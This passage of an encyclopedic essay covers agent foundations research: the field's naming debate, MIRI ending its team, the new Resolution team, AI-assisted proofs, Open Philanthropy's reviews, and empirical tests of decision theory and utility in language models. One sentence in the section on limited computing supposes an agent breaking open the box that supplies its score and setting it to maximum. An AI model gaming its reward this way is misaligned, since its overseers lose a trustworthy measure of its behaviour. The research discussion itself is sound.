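The label's breadth led some researchers to question the name. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* (2023), Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott use it for conceptual and formal work on the foundations of agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment. They say they mean something broader than "old-school MIRI-type Agent Foundations", which typically draws on decision theory and logic.

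Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked whether the name was "cursed" and listed some alternatives he had heard: "what are minds", "what are agents", "mathematical alignment" and "agent mechanics". The other two didn't take up the question. Nora Ammann was more concerned with the field's scope, and wanted it to be broad in its methods and assumptions but fairly narrow in the questions it tried to answer. Matt MacDermott did wonder, while discussing how to recruit established academics, whether "alignment theory" would suit them better, because they could then decide for themselves whether studying agency was a good way to approach the problem.

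*Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype* rejects the label and proposes "Foundations of Intelligent Systems" instead. Its author doubts that "agent" is the right word for the systems that will shape humanity's long-term future, and thinks that cognition can be largely separate from volition. The disagreement is also about what to study, because a researcher who expects powerful AI to have few goals of its own has less reason to start from a theory of goal-seeking.

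None of the alternative names replaced "agent foundations." Carnegie Mellon University hosted conferences called "Agent Foundations" in 2025 and 2026, and some of MIRI's former researchers kept the name when they moved to a new institution.

### From MIRI to Resolution

They needed a new institution because MIRI had given up the work. In its *June 2024 Newsletter* of 14 June, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that as AI advanced quickly, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and "sponsored" the team, increasingly doubted that this type of work would yield significant results in time. The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but decided against both.

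MIRI gave the time available as its reason for ending support. It praised the team's work and did not say that the theorems were wrong or the problems badly chosen. By then MIRI was mainly working to persuade governments and the public to halt the development of frontier AI. In a comment under the newsletter, someone at MIRI wrote that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the commenter thought it was good that the field existed. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding.

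Two years later, in the summer of 2026, Demski and Garrabrant were working together again, on a team with Gillen, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni that Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. Resolution is a nonprofit launched that June by researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the launch under the organization's first name, Sequent.

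Before anyone trains a superintelligence, Resolution wants reasons to be confident that the system will be safe. It is pursuing several lines of theory and experiment at once, in the hope that at least one succeeds, and plans to have 40 to 80 staff by 2028. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108 million in base funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving also funded MIRI under its former name, Open Philanthropy.

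The team's post says the team will continue in the spirit of MIRI's, and the tradition it describes is wider than the 2014 agenda. Several items on its list belong to topics in that agenda, including logical induction, updateless and functional decision theory, tiling agents, corrigibility, and reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets idealized agents reason about other agents as powerful as themselves. But Gillen also includes Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how training could produce a system with goals of its own. He also lists Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as one of many possible ways to describe the world.

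The team's current projects are narrower. One builds on Condensation, Eisenstat's theory of concepts. Another studies trust and legitimacy, continuing Demski's work on when one agent should trust another. A third looks for better foundations for game theory. Resolution lists agent foundations under game theory, alongside the design of rules and incentives, but that category covers only part of what the team says it does.

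| Who | What they study | Method | What they keep from 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein | Reliable, correctable agents with beneficial goals | Exact problem statements and theorems | All six topics |
| Less Wrong's tag page, following Demski and Garrabrant | Agents that are part of their world | Conceptual analysis and mathematics | All six topics, rearranged, with subsystem alignment added |
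| Altair | Optimization and which systems are agents | Definitions checked against examples, then proofs | World-models, but not decision theory |
| Ammann and colleagues | Agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment | Formal and conceptual work from many disciplines | Any topic, but none in particular |
| Gillen and his team | Minds, including concepts, trust and games | New theory, with help from AI | World-models, decision theory and Vingean reflection in current projects |

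Gillen largely accepts the argument that led MIRI to end its team. He thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority. He still sees value in adding to knowledge about alignment in case there is more time. Resolution is more hopeful, even though it thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years. It expects that people can apply some deep ideas from long-term agendas to existing language models, and that AI will speed up the research.

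### Research with AI assistance

The team joined partly to get access to that kind of automation, though Gillen isn't sure how much it will help. He had also worried that Resolution's work on automating research might make AI more capable in general and so leave less time. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid research that does this, but he adds that joining does not mean endorsing everything else the organization does.

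In March 2026 a Less Wrong user started a thread called *AI for Agent Foundations Etc.?* to ask how useful AI was for agent foundations research. One researcher replied that a colleague tried to give problems to language models about once a day. The researcher said the models were best at finding known facts and occasionally completed a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel, they were "almost always useless", producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

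In a later reply in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, written after Anthropic released its model Fable, the writer said AI had dramatically sped up their coding but was otherwise "still mostly Google Search Plus Plus". The March reply used the same nickname, so both probably describe the same small team.

In mathematics, AI was already doing much more than this. Resolution cites the refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. AI agents had found a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The Less Wrong user anaguma reported that Tristan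 Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent a year on the same problem with AI help and released computer-checked proofs of related results.

Neither result bears on the problems of agent foundations, and success on problems like these may not carry over to them. Mathematicians had stated the Erdős and Navier–Stokes problems exactly, so everyone knew what would count as a solution. For logical counterfactuals or naturalized induction, an exact statement is a large part of what researchers are looking for. Resolution acknowledges that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that AI does not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. AI could probably help sooner with narrower tasks, such as proving a tiling theorem without one of its assumptions.

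At least one example is close to the field's own subject. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), whose mathematics its author developed "with substantial AI assistance", models a person as a series of players who may fail to coordinate with their own future or counterfactual selves. It defines new kinds of equilibrium by varying a standard game theory test of whether a player could gain by departing from a strategy once and then returning to it. UDT 1.0's failure in the two-button puzzle is similar, because pressing red both times passes the standard test.

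## Whether a theory of ideal agents applies to real ones

Few of these theorems describe a machine that anyone could build. MIRI thought they mattered anyway, mainly because of an argument from the history of computer chess.

### The analogy with chess

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess. Poe correctly suspected that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but no move in chess does, so wheels and gears could never choose one.

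Claude Shannon's 1950 paper supplied the idea Poe had missed. A chess program can list every sequence of legal moves until each ends in a win, a loss or a draw, then work backwards, assuming both sides always pick their best move. *Unbounded analysis*, an essay on this way of doing research, notes that the tree of moves is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The tree is still far too large to search, but once Shannon had described the full search, he could suggest substitutes that need less computation, such as looking only a few moves ahead and counting the pieces. Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years later, after several more new ideas.

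Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess, although they conceded that applications have often come before theory.

MIRI (2015) used the analogy to find problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the task were much easier. Even with a computer the size of Jupiter, nobody knows how to write a program that would fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. AIXI's brute-force method works if the score it maximizes comes out of an indestructible box. But it uses its candidate world-programs only to predict what the agent will observe, and has no way to find the carbon atoms inside them. Even if someone labelled the atoms, the label would have to stay accurate when the system discovered that atoms are made of smaller particles.

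MIRI therefore distinguished problems that people can solve in principle but not in practice from problems they cannot solve even in principle, and chose to work on the second group. It put computer vision and language processing in the first group, on the assumption that an indestructible box supplies the questions and scores.

The chess example shows that an idealized solution can be useful even if nobody runs it. It is weaker evidence that agency will have such a solution, because Shannon started from an exact problem, with fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning. MIRI's other main example is probability theory, which helps engineers design systems that handle uncertainty even though nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Probability theory is closer to what MIRI hoped to produce, but MIRI chose it as an example after it had already succeeded.

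### What limited computing changes

When the agenda came out in December 2014, a critic objected that results about unbounded agents would not apply to finite systems. Kaj Sotala replied that a problem that is unsolved even with unlimited computing power is also unsolved with limited computing power.

Sotala's reply is right as long as the problem stays the same, because any program that works on a laptop would also work on the Jupiter-sized computer. But removing the limit on computing power can change the problem. Someone with the blueprint of a Rube Goldberg machine and unlimited computing power could simulate the machine and know where the ball would land. Logical uncertainty exists only because computing power is limited, so a theory of it has to include some limit, as logical induction does by allowing only traders that can be computed efficiently.

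The problem of trusting a successor also disappears if an agent can simulate its successor exactly. *Unbounded analysis* calls this a bad solution because it works only if the first agent is larger than the second. It recommends stating exactly what the model simplified away and requiring the next model to include it. Doing so here led researchers to agents that rely on proofs, and so to the Löbian obstacle. *Unbounded analysis* admits that this obstacle may be a product of the logical setup, but challenges anyone who thinks so to show how probabilistic reasoning avoids it.

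Other difficulties may get worse as computing power grows. If the box that supplies the score can be broken open, an exhaustive search will find the plan that does this and sets the score to its maximum, while a weaker search might not. Limited computing also creates problems that Shannon's full tree did not solve for chess, such as deciding what to calculate next and when to stop.

In another Less Wrong discussion, a defender of unbounded research proposed considering only unbounded algorithms that are limits of bounded ones. Solomonoff induction and searching for a proof both qualify, because a real computer can approximate them more and more closely. The critic in that discussion still preferred to start from finite resources and take the limit only at the last step, because taking it too early often creates paradoxes.

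Sotala's reply therefore works well for the diamond problem, which is hard with or without a limit on computation. But it doesn't show that real agents will have every difficulty that an unbounded agent has, or that only engineering would remain after the unbounded problem was solved.

### Whether agency has a simple theory

In *Realism about rationality* (2018), Richard Ngo questioned whether intelligence has a simple theory. He contrasted momentum, which has an exact definition and obeys simple laws, with evolutionary fitness, which is simple in thought experiments but messy in practice because it depends on the details of an organism and its surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, and he gave the belief in an ideal decision theory as an example of treating it like momentum.

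The essay *We are confused about agency* compares agency to biological life, which has some common principles but many different mechanisms. Its author, who works in agent foundations, thinks the theory of maximizing expected utility works quite well for ideal agents, but doubts that bounded agents have an equally clean theory.

A commenter replied that a correct theory of bounded agents should turn into a theory of unbounded agents as the bound is lifted. The author answered that this shows only what a clean theory of bounded agents would have to look like if there were one. The author's answer is stronger, because many theories of bounded agents could turn into the same theory of unbounded agents. Knowing that theory would therefore rule out some theories of bounded agents but not identify the correct one.

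In August 2025 Ngo wrote that he now endorsed something very close to the view he had criticized, and that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. His change of mind doesn't refute his original objection, though, and nobody has yet produced the simple theory that would.

### The dispute over experiments

Ngo was commenting on an essay by Alex Altair, *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025). Altair wrote that he found it hard to think of how experiments would be relevant to his work. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and creating them for an experiment would be too dangerous. He thinks existing models don't show the phenomenon he is studying. He also thinks researchers already have the information they need, including the mathematics of computation, but haven't worked out what follows from it. He models his approach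 on the theory of computation, much of which people developed before they had the machines it describes.

In the longest reply, an anonymous commenter pointed out that humans and current AI models are both available for testing. If a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, it's hard to see why anyone should trust it to apply to the first very powerful AI. The commenter added that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory, and that researchers don't know how far the systems they care about behave like agents.

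Altair answered that by "experiments" he hadn't meant all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and he plans to work out concrete applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years he didn't yet have such a theory, and he said he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more.

Another commenter, aysja, defended starting from thought, arguing that Galileo's principle of relativity, information theory and Turing machines all came largely from reasoning, and that most experiments also produce nothing useful. The anonymous critic replied that such theories succeeded only because scientists later used experiments to correct or confirm them.

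Both points can be true, because they concern different stages of the work. No experiment can show whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but someone has to study real systems to find out whether they meet those assumptions, and the critics doubt that they do. Altair's defence is reasonable for a theory that is still being built, but it also means that the theory hasn't yet passed any tests that would give us confidence in it.

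### Two outside assessments

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to settle the question by asking experts. MIRI submitted five recent results in highly reliable agent design, favoring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed four of the papers, with two advisers on each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student acted as external reviewers. The fifth result, logical induction, was not yet written up, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy reviewed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety.

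Before the reviews, Nate Soares predicted how the external reviewers would react. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, published his predictions:

| Paper | Predicted "bad" | Predicted "meh" | Predicted "good" | Overall verdict reported by Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
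| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

Open Philanthropy judged the output comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, very tentatively, that the agenda had limited potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered.

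MIRI had warned that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed whether or not it had made progress. Before the review, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that useful ideas in this field would probably have simple cores, which a reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem would think they could have come up with themselves. This makes the poor reviews weaker evidence against the agenda, but leaves outsiders with no quick way to recognize success.

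One internal reviewer of the paper on reflection doubted that logical paradoxes would cause serious trouble for practical AI. Soares mostly agreed, and wrote that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align such systems without a principled understanding of their reasoning, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

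Another internal reviewer wanted to know whether a given system behaves reasonably now, rather than how it behaves in the limit. The reviewer gave double Q-learning, which corrects a learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its situation is, as an example of good research. Soares replied that such research was a good use of effort, but machine-learning researchers were likely to do it without MIRI.

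He also argued that a practical method probably won't work if it approximates something that wouldn't work. This is a good reason to study ideals that engineers are trying to approximate. The argument is weaker for a neural network, because nobody chose an ideal theory of reasoning for the network to approximate.

Dewey raised this problem in his 2017 assessment of highly reliable agent design. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying, but he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone fix or avoid a problem in that system. Assuming the work matured, he gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place, and about a 10% chance when he took other research into account. He was about 75% confident that research on training systems to reason in ways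 that people demonstrate or approve of was more promising.

Soares replied that he didn't expect advanced AI to need bug-free code or a proof of safety. He worried about early design choices that seem small but are hard to undo. He compared them to an early-1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security flaws decades later. He cited Bayesian justifications in machine learning as an example of how he expected theory to help.

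MIRI's funding continued after both assessments. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years, awarded largely because a respected machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical, but now thought there was a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. In February 2019 it recommended a further $2,652,500 over two years, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*.

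The reviewers made these judgements when the agenda was a few years old, and they never saw logical induction in its finished form. Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, which is roughly the case in which the advisers expected the agenda to help least. Companies also now train language models on human examples and feedback, which is closer to Dewey's preferred approach than to MIRI's, although it hasn't solved alignment either.

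### Tests on real systems

A result about real agents doesn't have to assume that they are ideal. The theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) requires an agent to perform well, but not perfectly, and the proof recovers the agent's knowledge from its choices.

Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time, and an agent will press it 100 times. Before starting, the agent must choose one of two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A capable agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. It picks "more than k" when k is 10 and "at most k" when k is 50. It switches at around 30, so an observer who varies k can estimate the 30% probability without looking inside the agent. Longer tasks give more exact estimates. Richens and colleagues prove that agents that pursue only immediate goals don't have to reveal such probabilities.

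The theorem supports the hope that general competence forces agents to share some structure. But it covers only agents that see their whole environment, not agents that are part of a larger world. It also doesn't solve the diamond problem, because the observer learns how likely one known state is to follow another but not where the agent's model represents carbon atoms.

Other researchers have asked whether language models have preferences as orderly as the theory assumes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes from a list of 500 they preferred. They tested for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. In the largest models the rate was below 1%. Larger models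 also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average value of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

This is evidence against the view that utility functions describe only imaginary agents, but consistent answers don't show that a model has goals. A program that always preferred whichever outcome came first in the alphabet would have no cycles in its preferences. To show that a model pursues its stated preferences, researchers would have to find the same ranking in its behavior over long tasks, including when nobody asks it to choose.

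Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues (2024) tested models on decision theory more directly in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. They measured how well a model could reason about such problems with questions whose answers all decision theorists would accept, and measured its attitudes with questions on which decision theorists disagree. Models that did better on the first set tended to give answers closer to evidential decision theory on the second, and a model's attitudes were fairly consistent across types of question.

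MIRI's researchers had expected capable agents to move away from causal decision theory, and this result fits. The support is weak, however, because language models are trained on writing about Newcomb's problem and may be repeating the arguments that appear there most often. The result also doesn't favour functional decision theory over evidential decision theory, since both imply taking one box. The models are more than two years old, so the finding may not describe current ones.

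Solomonoff induction, an idealized theory, has apparently led to a correct prediction about real systems. Under Altair's essay, the researcher Cole Wyeth reported having predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting data drawn from Solomonoff's distribution without extra training, and they apparently were. Wyeth also cited work by Peter Bloem, who found that first training a model on similar data made it better at predicting text. Wyeth called the connection "very loose".

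In 2026 a Less Wrong commenter who had given a talk on agent foundations in Tokyo complained that the field hadn't caught up with deep learning. The commenter argued that its mathematics is supposed to apply to any agent, so researchers should be able to ask whether ChatGPT uses logical induction or functional decision theory while computing an answer, or whether Gemini updates its beliefs in the way infra-Bayesianism describes. The papers the commenter had seen mostly just asked the models questions, which doesn't require a mathematical theory of agency.

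Part of the difficulty is that researchers can't tell from the theorems what to look for. For example, any finite set of a model's answers is compatible with the guarantees of logical induction. A useful test would need a version of the theory with bounds at finite times, or a claim about a model's internal structure that researchers could check with interpretability tools. The commenter thought the attempt would be worthwhile even if it failed, because researchers would then learn why the mathematics doesn't help with real systems.
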